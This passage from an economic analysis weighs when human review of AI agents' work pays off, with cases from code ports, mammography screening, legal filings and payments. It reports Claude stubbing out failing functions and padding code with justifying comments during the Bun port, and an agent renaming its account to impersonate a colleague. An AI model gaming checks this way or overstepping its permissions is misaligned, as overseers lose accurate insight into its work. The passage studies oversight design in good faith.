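A firm can raise the limit by buying better checking tools or hiring more reviewers. Faster checking helps more as agents improve. In GDPval's arithmetic, halving review to 54.5 minutes raises the ceiling on speed-up from 3.56 to about 6.8. But with GPT-5's 39% pass rate and one try, the actual speed-up rises only from 1.12 to 1.32, because most of the expert's time goes to redoing failed drafts.

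Measured gains from such tools are modest so far. In the Magentic-UI experiments, adding a checklist to the agent's log barely shortened the average check. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studies GitHub's Copilot as an automated reviewer. At any given moment, an open pull request that Copilot had reviewed was about 4% more likely to merge than an unreviewed one if a person wrote it, and about 21% less likely if a bot did. The paper suggests that the bots' contributions may be of lower quality or a worse fit for the project. Time to merge measures only how quickly a change got through, so a faster merge could also result from a weak check.

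Hiring reviewers shortens the queue but doesn't increase how much each one can review, because each output still takes just as long to read. To bring each reviewer's load back to its early 2025 level, the software company would have needed about twice as many reviewers as it had in 2026. The new reviewers would also have had to be able to judge the code, and most people with that skill were presumably busy producing more code.

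Replacing the human reviewer with a second AI system removes the limit set by human capacity, but it still adds delay. In one of Lijo's tests, a smaller model drafted 20 financial briefs and a larger one checked every figure. The checker found nothing to correct, and the larger model working alone also made no errors. The arrangement with a checker cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long.

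## Reviewing only some outputs

A firm can review only some of its agents' outputs, instead of using faster checking tools or extra reviewers to check everything. If it can tell in advance which outputs are more likely to be wrong, or which mistakes would cost more, it usually does best to review only those outputs. Deming's all-or-nothing rule doesn't apply here, because it assumes that nothing distinguishes one part from another before inspection.

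### The selection rule

The net-value formula works for a single output as well as for the average one. Let pᵢ be the probability that output i is wrong, and give the other quantities the same subscript. A person should review output i if

pᵢ·dᵢ·(Lᵢ − Rᵢ) > cᵢ + wᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)·fᵢ·Kᵢ

The left side is the expected loss that reviewing this output avoids, and the right side is the full cost of checking it. If all outputs are alike, the condition holds for all of them or none.

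Suppose the claims office has a program that flags 200 of every 1,000 claims, and that the flagged claims include 16 of the 20 wrong decisions. The other figures stay as before.

| Claims reviewed | Wrong decisions among them | Losses avoided | Reviewers' time | False rejections | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 20 | $2,660 | $2,000 | $98 | $562 |
| The 200 flagged | 16 | $2,128 | $400 | $18 | $1,710 |
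| The 800 unflagged | 4 | $532 | $1,600 | $80 | −$1,148 |

The agent errs on 8% of the flagged claims and 0.5% of the others, and review breaks even at an error rate of about 1.6%. An office that reviews everything therefore gains $1,710 on the flagged claims and loses $1,148 on the rest. Selective review can also pay when full review does not. If the agent erred on only 10 of 1,000 claims, and eight of those errors were among the 200 flagged claims, reviewing everything would lose $769, while reviewing only the flagged claims would gain about $645.

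The office can also spend longer on each flagged claim. At an 8% error rate, the best check by Lijo's formula takes about 3.7 minutes and catches 89% of errors, which raises the gain from $1,710 to about $1,950. At a 0.5% error rate, the formula also shows that it is best not to check at all.

The cost of an error matters as much as its probability. An unflagged claim with a 0.5% chance of being wrong is worth a two-minute check if an error would cost more than about $610.

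*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on machines that recognise patterns. Chow's machine could refuse, at a fixed cost, to classify a pattern, and should do so when its chance of being wrong exceeded that cost divided by the cost of an error. If reviewers caught every error, rejected nothing correct and caused no delay, the claims office's rule would have the same form, with Deming's ratio, c/(L − R), as the threshold for each claim.

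Flagging also costs money. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) describes a workflow in which a cheap screening step passes doubtful work to an AI reviewer. Compared with reviewing everything, screening lowers the total spent on review if it costs less than the reviews it avoids. For the claims office, that limit is $1.60 per claim, since 80% of claims skip a $2 review. But errors that pass the screen never reach a reviewer. Once the office counts the losses from those errors and the savings from fewer false rejections, screening is better than full review only if it costs less than about $1.15 per claim.

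### How good the flag has to be

If the office picked its 200 claims at random, they would contain about four wrong decisions, and reviewing them would gain the office $112. Reviewing 200 flagged claims gains more than full review only if they contain at least eight of the 20 wrong decisions. If they contain three or fewer, the office loses money by reviewing them.

The most convenient flag is the agent's own stated confidence. Chatrath and colleagues tested how well it works using READY, a method for deciding before deployment how much review an agent needs. They gave 750 clinical-audit cases to 16 agent systems. In each case, the agent searched a patient's record to determine, for example, whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It answered yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and stated its confidence as a percentage. Answers below a confidence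 threshold would go to a clinician. The researchers chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

The reliability of the whole arrangement is

(share unreviewed × accuracy of the unreviewed answers) + (share reviewed × accuracy after review)

The review figures mentioned earlier, 39.2% for GPT-5.4 and 29.6% for Claude Sonnet 5, come from this study. It measured how well each system's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. On this scale, 0.5 means confidence separates them no better than chance, and 1 means right answers always have higher confidence than wrong ones.

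| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong | 0.601 | 0.681 |
| Review needed if reviewed answers are right 80% of the time | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| Review needed if they are right 90% of the time | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Review needed if they are always right | 27.2% | 25.6% |

A system met the target only if its test results established with 95% confidence that it was at least 76% reliable. Estimated reliability was 82.8% for GPT-5.4 and 85.6% for Sonnet 5. Across the 16 systems, accuracy and the quality of the confidence signal were almost unrelated, so a firm can't infer one from the other.

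No clinician reviewed answers in this study, and the main results assume that reviewed answers are right 90% of the time. The paper's figures imply that about 45% of the answers sent to review were wrong. To reach 90%, reviewers would have to correct nearly four in five of the wrong answers and leave every right answer unchanged. Participants in the Magentic-UI experiments caught only about half of the wrong answers. At that rate, reviewed answers would be right about 79% of the time, and the row that assumes 80% would be the better guide. If reviewers were perfect, the ten-point gap between the two systems would almost disappear, so the gap depends on the reviewers as well as the agents.

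The two systems were also less alike in accuracy than the headline figures of 72.8% and 72.5% suggest. Those figures come from the half of the cases used to choose thresholds. On the other half, the paper's breakdown by type of answer implies about 69% for GPT-5.4 and 75% for Sonnet 5. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which sells evaluation services, so it has an interest in showing that ordinary accuracy scores are not enough. They did publish the recalculations with other assumptions about reviewers, which make their main comparison look less firm.

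### When the agent is confidently wrong

A flag based on confidence misses wrong outputs in which the agent states high confidence. Suppose 18 of the claims office's 20 errors are of this kind, so the 200 flagged claims contain only two. Reviewing those 200 loses the office about $154. The other 800 have an error rate of 2.25%, so reviewing them would gain about $716.

In READY, some of Google's Gemini models stated 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases. If the most confident two-thirds of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers had been accepted without review, nearly one in five of them would have been wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, so there were few possible thresholds for review, and it met the 76% target only when every case went to a reviewer.

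The type of answer was sometimes more informative than the confidence. Across all systems, average confidence was 89% for both "yes" and "no" answers, but the "yes" answers were right 86% of the time and the "no" answers 66%. Chatrath and colleagues also tested a rule that sent every "indeterminate" answer to review and used confidence only for the others. They expected it to waste reviewers' time, but it sent slightly fewer cases to review on average than confidence alone (48.9% against 53.0%), because indeterminate answers were often wrong. Within each type, confidence still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, so a firm should use both type and confidence. If the claims agent wrongly refuses claims more often than it wrongly pays them, the office can flag refusals for review whatever confidence the agent states.

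A firm can also use records of how employees handled similar work to decide which steps a person should review, without relying on the agent's assessment of its own output. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, did this with a log of 251,734 purchasing cases at a multinational company. Their method sends a step to a person if the company has faced the same situation fewer than 50 times, if a lot of money is at stake, or if what happened next in that situation varied too much in the past, as measured by entropy.

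### Errors that spread

The share of steps that skip review overstates how many cases avoid delay, because one flagged step is enough to make a case wait for a reviewer. With Pal and Bhattacharya's limit set at two bits, 72.2% of steps could go ahead without a person, but only 49.6% of whole cases could. At a stricter limit of 1.5 bits, the figures were 53.3% and 7.1%.

Pal and Bhattacharya used the same log to simulate an agent that always takes the most common next step, and tested it on later cases. Tightening the limit from 2.25 bits to 1.5 raised human interventions from 1.90 to 3.02 per case and the share of cases without an unreviewed mistake from 45.2% to 55.6%. That is about 11 more interventions for each additional case that goes right. At the claims office's $2 per check, the stricter limit pays for itself if a failed case costs more than about $22. The simulation overstates the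 benefit of review because it treats every reviewed step as correct. It may also understate the agent's reliability, because it counts any choice that differs from what actually happened as a mistake, even a reasonable one.

One mistake can also cause others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* distinguishes contamination, in which the agent keeps and reuses a wrong result, from a cascade, in which one error affects several later events. In the selection rule, a step's loss L has to include the damage to later steps that rely on it. If the claims agent looks up the wrong policy at the start, the decision will be wrong even if every later step is correct. Checking the policy number takes seconds, so it may be worth doing even though the agent rarely gets it wrong.

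Spreading errors give a reason for partial review even when all outputs are alike. Reviewing everything or nothing is best only if the value of one check doesn't depend on how many others the firm makes. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, it does depend on that. Let u be the share of actions that nobody reviews, h the expected harm from one unreviewed action when everything else is reviewed, and β (beta) how strongly errors spread. The average cost per action then has the form

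(1 − u)·c + u·h·(1 + β·u)

The first part is the cost of review. The second is the harm, which grows faster than u. The cost is lowest at

u* = (c − h)/(2·β·h)

If β is 1.5 and h is 0.3 of the review cost, the firm should leave 78% of actions unreviewed. If h is a third of the review cost, that share drops to 67%. The firm should review everything when h is above the review cost, nothing when h is below a quarter of it, and only some actions when h is in between.

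In the 78% case, partial review costs about 27% less than full review but only 3% less than no review, so the exact share matters little. Errors that spread can make a large difference in other cases. At a 1% error rate, the claims office would normally do best without review. But if the agent used its earlier decisions as precedents for later ones, and β was 1.5, then by the formula the office should review about 79% of claims. The book says no one has measured h or β for agents in use, so nobody knows whether 1.5 is realistic.

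### Reviewers who tire

Reviewing one output can also make the next review less reliable. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who approves or blocks a coding agent's actions. An AI model scores the risk of 125 actions and sends those above a threshold to the reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action they see until they have reviewed a set number of actions. Each further review then lowers their catch rate by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. A dangerous action can take effect because it scored below the threshold or because the tired reviewer approved it.

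| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Safest share to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that take effect at that share | Dangerous actions that take effect if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For all three reviewers, sending every action to review let more dangerous actions through than sending about two-thirds of all actions. Turan points out that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. In the formula, reviewers never recover after a break, and a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes. Two-thirds of the actions were dangerous by Turan's own labels, so the 64% and 72% don't apply to a claims office where 2% of decisions are wrong.

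The mechanism could still matter there. Reading 1,000 claims at two minutes each takes about 33 hours, most of a working week. Suppose a reviewer who reads that many catches only 35% of the wrong decisions, while one who reads 200 flagged claims catches 70%. The first catches seven errors, and the second catches eleven with a fifth of the reading. But if the flagged claims are harder to judge, the catch rate on them may be below 70%. Chatrath and colleagues make the same point about the cases that READY sends to clinicians.

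The figure c leaves out fatigue. Each extra claim leaves the reviewer less attention for the others, and it also lengthens the queue when reviewers are busy. An office with limited attention should therefore start with the claims where review gains most per minute and stop before it reaches those that are barely profitable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that automated monitoring direct reviewers to the cases that need judgement, while a named person keeps the final decision. It also warns that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about people who review an AI system's suggestions hold for an agent's autonomous actions. Nobody yet knows how many approvals a day a typical reviewer can handle well.

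### Random audits of unflagged outputs

If reviewers read only flagged outputs, the firm can't learn from their reviews how many errors are in the rest. The claims office's reviewers find about 11 wrong decisions in each 200 flagged claims, and they would find the same number whether the other 800 claims contained four wrong decisions or forty. With forty, the unflagged claims would have an error rate of 5%, and the office should be reviewing them too. Complaints reveal only some of these errors, because a claimant who was paid too much has no reason to complain.

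The office therefore needs people to check a random sample of the unflagged claims. If it chose them any other way, it would be looking for errors where it already expects them, and could miss the ones the agent is confident about. If auditors check one unflagged claim in 50, each error they find represents about 50 errors among the unflagged claims. The office can add that estimate to the number of errors in the flagged claims, adjusted for those that reviewers miss, and divide by the total number of claims to get the agent's overall error rate. If it used only the flagged claims, it would put that rate at 8% instead of 2%.

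At 10,000 claims a month, auditing one unflagged claim in 50 means 160 audits. If a thorough audit takes ten minutes, the audits cost $1,600 a month, about 9% of the $17,100 that selective review gains. The auditors would need just over six months to check 1,000 claims. Among those, they would find about five errors if the error rate on unflagged claims was still 0.5%, and about 16 if it had risen to the break-even rate. Slow changes therefore take months to notice. But if a new version of the agent's model raised the rate to 20%, the auditors would find about eight errors in the first week.

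This is a looser test than proving that checking can stop, which takes hundreds of audits without an error. The office only needs to know whether its flag still works. Flags often look better on the cases used to design them than on new ones. In READY, when the researchers set the threshold to just meet the reliability target on the old cases, only 46% of the policies met it on new ones. When they aimed five points higher, 95% did. Chatrath and colleagues also advise testing again whenever the agent, its tools or the mix of cases changes materially.

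The office can also use audits to improve the flag. If several of the errors found in unflagged claims involve the same kind of policy, it can start flagging every claim under that kind of policy.

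## Which tasks repay review

Firms rarely publish the figures needed to apply the formula to real work. Courts, screening trials and experiments have established some of them, and the rest are guesses. Where the loss per escaped error is unknown, the calculations below show how large it has to be before review pays for itself.

### Code that no test covers

Suppose an engineer who costs the firm $100 an hour spends half an hour reviewing an agent's change to a program, so the review costs $50. The hourly cost and the review time are guesses. Suppose also that the review catches 39% of hidden defects, the rate Dissanayake and colleagues measured in their coding experiment.

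The error rate can be very high if nothing tests the code before a person sees it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* covers 1,750 attempts at 50 programming tasks by agents running on four models. One model submitted work every time, but only 44% of its submissions passed an external check, so a firm that accepted them all would have had an error rate of 56%.

If delay and false rejections cost nothing, review pays when L − R, the extra cost of a defect after release, is more than $50/(p·d). That threshold is about $230 at an error rate of 56% and about $1,280 at a guessed error rate of 10%. Tracing and repairing one fault in a running system can take an engineer two days, which costs $1,600 before counting customers' losses. Review therefore pays for itself on most code that a business relies on. The thresholds are probably a little high, since people find obvious faults more easily than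 the hidden ones in the experiment.

Reviewing untested code is only a cost if a defect costs almost nothing extra after release, as with a prototype that the firm will discard after a demonstration. Good tests can also make review not worth paying for. If they cut the error rate to 1%, human review pays only when a defect costs at least about $12,800 more after release.

### Code with strong tests: the Bun port

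Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript, in the programming language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used Anthropic's Claude to convert it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. The Zig version had 535,496 lines. The conversion took 11 days in May 2026, with up to about 64 copies of Claude working at once, and added just over a million lines.

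Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests, which could run against both versions because they are written in TypeScript, not Zig. They make more than a million individual checks on each of the three platforms for which he gives counts. He merged the new code only after the whole suite had passed on all six platforms. He did not skip or delete any tests, and he confirmed by hand that they were running.

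Two more copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. Sumner read a lot of the new code next to the old, but he spent most of the 11 days watching the process and correcting it. At one point, Claude was replacing functions that caused errors with empty placeholders to get the code to compile, and writing long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and a few hours later Claude had stopped doing both.

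After the code was merged but before it was released, Claude carried out 11 rounds of security review, and an automatic tool fed random input to the parts of Bun that read files. Anthropic began shipping the Rust version inside Claude Code on June 17, and Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) found that his own copy of Claude Code contained a version number that Bun had not yet released, which supports the claim that Anthropic was using the Rust version.

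Even so, 19 known regressions (faults that the old version did not have) escaped. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, an operation sat inside a debugging check. Zig ran it in every build, but Rust removed it from the build that users receive, so part of live reload broke.

Reading every new line before the merge would probably have cost more than it saved. At 400 lines an hour, which is a guess, it would have taken one person about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. At $100 an hour, that is about $252,000, compared with the $165,000 that Sumner gives as the list price of the computing. A reader who caught 39% of the 19 regressions would have found about seven. To justify the reading, each of those would have had to cost more than about $34,000 if missed, even before counting the cost of a year's delay.

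However, Sumner's own supervision was an input. Without it, the placeholders might have stayed in the code for much longer.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, and his count includes only the regressions found so far. The port also had an advantage that most software changes lack, because the old program already defined the correct behaviour and had thorough tests for it. An agent that adds a new feature has no such reference, so the error rate left after testing will usually be higher. Review would again be worthwhile if the tests were sparse or if one missed error could do great damage.

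### Sign-off after outages at Amazon

One error in the code for Amazon's retail site can do a lot of damage. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites a Financial Times report of four high-severity incidents in one week, including one in which shoppers could not check out for six hours. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, cites the same newspaper on an internal plan to require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

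Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools are false. It confirms that one of the incidents involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It says none of the incidents involved AI-written code. Roytburg also describes an internal note, obtained by CNBC, that promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

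Amazon does confirm adding a review rule after a different incident, in December 2025, when a fault interrupted a cost-reporting service in one region of AWS, its cloud business. The Financial Times blamed an AI tool, while Amazon blames misconfigured access rights. Amazon's remedies include "mandatory peer review for production access", a rule about access to live systems, not about AI.

A review rule limited to critical code makes sense under the formula. Suppose tests are good enough that only one change in 10,000 would take down the checkout. With a $50 review and a 39% catch rate, review pays if an outage costs more than about $1.3 million. Six hours without sales at a retailer of Amazon's size probably costs more than that. But a reviewer could have caught the engineer's mistake only by knowing that the wiki was out of date. Amazon also says its systems let the error spread further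 than it should have. If Amazon limits that spread, L falls and the case for a second signature weakens.

### The second reader in breast screening

The evidence against a human check is strongest in breast screening. Software that scores X-rays is not an agent, but it raises the same question of whether another person should look. Standard practice in Sweden is for two radiologists to read every mammogram, and the second reading takes as long as the first.

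The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to AI-supported reading. The software scored each woman's images for cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

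The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one, and which include cancers that screening missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with the same rate of false alarms. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI reduced the reading workload by 44.2%.

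The 12% reduction in interval cancers in AusDoc's headline could easily be due to chance. The researchers tested a weaker claim, that the rate with AI was not more than 20% higher. The data are consistent with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the result narrowly met that test.

In the worst case the data allow, dropping most second readings would leave about 0.32 more interval cancers per 1,000 women. Double reading takes 2,000 readings per 1,000 women, so a 44.2% cut saves about 880, or about 2,800 for each additional interval cancer. At a guessed $10 a reading, that is $28,000, which is probably less than the harm from a late diagnosis, so in that case the second reader would still be worth paying. But the best estimate is that the second reader prevents no interval cancers compared with the AI process, and the rise in cancers found supports this. On current evidence, then, a second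 human reading of images that the software scores as low-risk adds expense without benefit.

Other trials have had similar results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial that replaced one of two radiologists with AI and compared both arrangements on the same women's images. AI with one radiologist found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists. AI alone found about 2% fewer than two radiologists, which the researchers judged non-inferior.

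There is less evidence for also removing the remaining radiologist. A Spanish trial of 31,301 women left low-risk images unread, according to the Institut national du cancer, France's cancer agency. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that radiologists read only about a third of the examinations. The detection rate rose by 15%, but nearly 15% more women were recalled for further tests. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the health service weighs finding cancers earlier against recalling healthy women. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announces a smaller step, a trial of nearly 700,000 women in which one specialist instead of two would read most images, and a specialist would still see every scan.

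A second human reader of mammograms would become worthwhile again if the software's error rate rose. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 past NHS mammograms. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the system cut reading time by 32%. But when 12 sites ran it on current patients, the images differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to reset the system's threshold. A screening service that drops second readers should therefore keep checking a random sample of mammograms.

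### When a person overrules the AI's alarm

The evidence is mixed for arbitration, another review in the same clinics, in which other readers decide whether to recall a woman when the first two disagree. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* studied records of 50,000 women from two NHS centres. Twenty-two readers arbitrated the 8,732 cases that needed it. The final results with AI as the second reader were no worse than with two human readers, within a margin of five percentage points.

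The human reviewers helped by cancelling many of the AI's false alarms, but they also cancelled some correct recalls of women whose cancer appeared before or at the next screening. In the formula, the agent's output is now a recall. A false rejection cancels a correct recall, so it costs far more than the $10 in the claims office.

If a needless recall costs $500 and a cancer dismissed now and found later costs $50,000 (both guesses), arbitration does more good than harm only if it cancels more than 100 false alarms for each cancer it dismisses. The study's summary does not give that ratio, so it is unclear whether arbitration pays for itself. Better explanations from the software could make arbitration more worth keeping, because readers may be dismissing signs they cannot see for themselves.

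### Invented citations in court filings and reports

Some errors take little work to find but can be expensive if missed, and invented legal citations are the clearest example. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York federal judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a court-appointed special master in California found that about nine of the 27 citations in a brief were wrong in some way, including at least two to decisions that did not exist. He ordered the two law firms involved to pay about $31,100 and denied the brief's request for disclosure of evidence.

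Looking up 27 citations at three minutes each takes about 80 minutes and, at $300 an hour, costs about $405, a small fraction of the cost of writing a brief. The time per citation and the hourly rate are guesses. The check should find nearly every invented decision, because a decision is either in the database or not. If the loss from an invented citation is $31,100, review pays when more than about 1.3% of briefs contain one. If the loss is $5,000, the threshold is about 8%. Nobody knows the true rate. Courts do not catch every offender, which raises the threshold. If they caught half, it would be about 2.6% in the first case.

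Invented citations also do much harm beyond the fines. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, also in 2025, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations and referred them to the bar, reasoning that fines alone were not deterring lawyers. A firm can withdraw a brief, but it can't easily recover the trust of the judge or the client. The extra hour or two needed to check citations rarely matters unless a deadline is close, so the review is worth the time.

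Having a person check that cited decisions exist would add no reliability if the drafting software looked up each citation and left out any it could not find. A reviewer would still have to read the decisions to check that they support the argument. This may take hours, but it is probably worthwhile for the few that the argument depends on.

The same calculation applies to consultancy reports. In 2025, Deloitte refunded part of its fee of about A$440,000 to the Australian government for a report on the welfare system that cited nonexistent academic works and attributed an invented quotation to a court judgment. How much of Deloitte's loss came from the refund and how much from the publicity is uncertain. If such a report has 150 references and each takes five minutes to look up, the check takes 12.5 hours. At A$200 an hour, that is A$2,500, or about 0.6% of the fee. The check pays for itself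 if one report in 20 has invented references and their discovery costs the firm more than A$50,000.

### Customer-service replies

By contrast, most replies to customers are not worth reviewing. Suppose an employee who costs $25 an hour can check a reply in one minute. If 5% of replies are wrong and the employee catches half of those, review pays only if a wrong reply costs about $17 more than correcting it in time. These figures are guesses. A wrong answer about opening hours takes one more message to fix, so checking it costs more than it saves and makes the customer wait. If the agent can promise a refund or cancel a policy, a wrong reply may cost hundreds of dollars, so those replies are worth checking.

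Companies' cuts to support staff do not directly test this. Salesforce cut 4,000 support roles, and its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said he needed fewer people, according to Roytburg. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 agents. In 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. Also in 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts it had made after introducing a voice bot and admitted that it had misjudged whether it needed the roles.

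Klarna and the bank brought people back to talk to customers, not to check the AI's replies before they were sent. Their experience suggests that the AI handled some requests badly and that managers underestimated how many. This supports letting customers reach a person when they need one. Under that arrangement, the customer finds the error after the reply has gone out, and the firm pays for human help only in the conversations that go wrong. Reviewing every reply would be worth the expense if errors were both serious and hard for the customer to notice, as with tax or medical advice.

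### Payments and other actions that nobody can undo

When an agent pays invoices, the value of review depends on how much of a wrong payment the firm can get back. Suppose that 0.5% of payments are wrong, that a reviewer catches 70% of them, and that a check costs $2. Let s be the share of a wrong payment that the firm never recovers. Leaving out the small repair cost, review pays on any payment larger than

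c / (p·d·s)

If the firm loses 20% of each wrong payment, review pays for itself only on payments above about $2,900. If the firm can never recover anything, that threshold falls to about $570. If its bank reverses nearly all mistakes and it loses only 2%, the threshold rises to about $28,600. These values are all guesses, but they show how much the right to reverse a payment is worth. Waiting for review does little harm if the invoice is not due for a week.

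*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* finds that restoring the agent's own state to an earlier point would have been enough in only 35 of 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or rule that the restored agent would have followed again. Restoring an agent can also make things worse, because it can repeat a payment it has already made. Ordinary software avoids duplicates by giving each request a fixed label, but a restored agent writes a new request, which may not match the old label. A person who approves payments therefore needs to see a list of those already made, as well as the request.

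A reviewer may need to approve only a few actions. In one run that the paper describes, an agent in a simulated software company was supposed to ask a colleague where some code was located. It renamed its own account to the colleague's name, sent the question to someone else and waited for a reply that never came. Only two of its 98 actions, renaming the account and sending the message, changed anything outside the agent. Reviewing those two would have taken a few minutes. A reviewer who saw the account change would probably have stopped it. In the actual run, nobody restored the old name.

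### Decisions too fast for a person

A card company decides in a fraction of a second whether to let a payment through or block it as fraud. If it handles 1,000 payments a minute and a person needs two minutes to review each one, reviewing them all would take 2,000 people working at once. Suppose each review costs $2, the software decides one payment in 1,000 wrongly, reviewers catch 70% of those errors, and an error that is missed costs $100 more than one that is caught. Review would then prevent about seven cents of losses per payment, far less than the $2 it costs.

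Reviewing each payment before it goes through would lose money even if the reviewer were free, because some buyers give up while waiting. If one buyer in 20 abandons a $60 purchase, and the shop earns $6 on each sale, the delay costs 30 cents per payment. These figures are guesses, but the conclusion doesn't depend on their exact values because the gain from review is so small.

People can still correct some decisions after they take effect. A wrongly blocked card is easy to fix, because the customer can phone and an employee can unblock it, but a fraudulent payment is harder to recover. Checking a payment before it goes through becomes worthwhile when the payment can wait and the risk is high. If the software estimates a 10% chance of fraud on a $2,000 transfer and would otherwise let it through, a two-minute check avoids about $140 of losses on average, which is well worth a short hold.

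### The tasks side by side

In the table, M marks a measured value and G marks a guess. "Work" means the time a person would need to do the task without the agent.

| Task | Error rate before this review | Loss per escaped error | Check compared with work | Catch rate | Reversible? | Cost of delay | Review today | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code without tests | 56% for one model (M), 10% typical (G) | $1,600 or more (G) | Half an hour, a fraction of the work (G) | 39% (M) | Usually, unless data are lost | Low (G) | Input | Throwaway code, or good tests |
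| Code with strong tests | About 1% (G); 19 known regressions in the Bun port (M) | Below $12,800 for most changes (G) | About 40% for Bun (G) | 39% (M) | Usually | Up to a year for Bun (G) | Cost, if people read every line | Code that can cause a large outage |
| Second reader of low-risk mammograms | 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (M) | Very high, borne by the patient | 100% | No gain over the AI process found (M) | No | Low (G) | Cost | Software whose error rate rises on new patients |
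| Arbitration of AI recalls | Not established | $500 for a needless recall (G) | About 100% (G) | Stops false and true alarms (M) | Partly, at the next screening | Days (G) | Mixed | A known ratio of false to true alarms stopped |
| Legal citations | 9 of 27 in one brief (M); overall rate unknown | $5,000 to $31,100 in fines and costs (M), plus reputation | A few percent (G) | Near 100% for invented cases (G) | Partly | Low (G) | Input | Software that blocks unverified citations |
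| Consultancy references | Unknown | Part of a A$440,000 fee (M), plus reputation | Under 1% of the fee (G) | Near 100% for invented works (G) | Partly | Low (G) | Input | Software that blocks unverified references |
| Routine customer replies | 5% (G) | Under $17 (G) | 20% (G) | 50% (G) | Yes | The customer waits | Cost | Replies that commit the firm to money, or errors customers can't notice |
| Payments | 0.5% (G) | 20% of the amount (G) | Two minutes (G) | 70% (G) | Only partly | Low (G) | Input above about $2,900, cost below | A right to reverse payments |
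| Fraud blocking on card purchases | 0.1% (G) | $100 (G) | No person could do it in time | 70% (G) | A block yes, a payment rarely | 30 cents per payment (G) | Cost | A risky payment that can wait |

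## Who bears the cost of an uncaught error

When a screening clinic misses a cancer, the patient bears the greatest loss, although the clinic decided how many people would read the image. A firm deciding whether to pay for review of an AI agent's work counts its own losses. It includes the losses of clients and outsiders only if something makes it pay for them. Review can therefore be worthwhile when everyone's losses are counted but only a cost to the firm that pays the reviewer.

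### Dividing the claims office's loss

The claims office's $200 is the combined loss to the company and its client, the insurer. Suppose the company bears only $50 of it, for staff time spent on complaints and corrections, and the client bears the other $150, mostly in overpayments it never recovers. Suppose also that a wrong decision causes claimants an external loss of $400 on average, after subtracting what overpaid claimants gain. The agent still errs on 2% of claims, and a two-minute check still catches 70% of the errors.

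| Whose losses count | Loss per escaped error | Net value of a two-minute check | Break-even error rate | Best checking time, by Lijo's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | $50 | −$1.54 | 7.5% | None |
| The company and its client | $200 | +$0.56 | 1.6% | 82 seconds |
| The company, its client and the claimant | $600 | +$6.16 | 0.5% | 3 minutes 15 seconds |

If the agent errs on between 0.5% and 7.5% of claims, review is worth having for the company, the client and claimants taken together, but the company loses money on it. At 10,000 claims a month, dropping review saves the company about $15,400 but lets 140 more errors through, which cost the client $21,000 and claimants $56,000.

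Selective review narrows the disagreement. In the earlier example, a program flagged 200 of every 1,000 claims, and the agent erred on 8% of those. That is just above the company's own break-even rate, so it would choose to review them. The unflagged claims, with an error rate of 0.5%, are hardly worth checking even when everyone's losses count. However, the company gains only about $30 per 1,000 claims from this review, while everyone together gains about $6,190. If the flagging program costs more than three cents a claim, the company has no reason to use it.

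Some external losses reduce the value of review. If stopping a correct payment costs the waiting claimant $100, the total value of review falls from $6.16 to about $5.18 per claim.

### An economy of unverified agents

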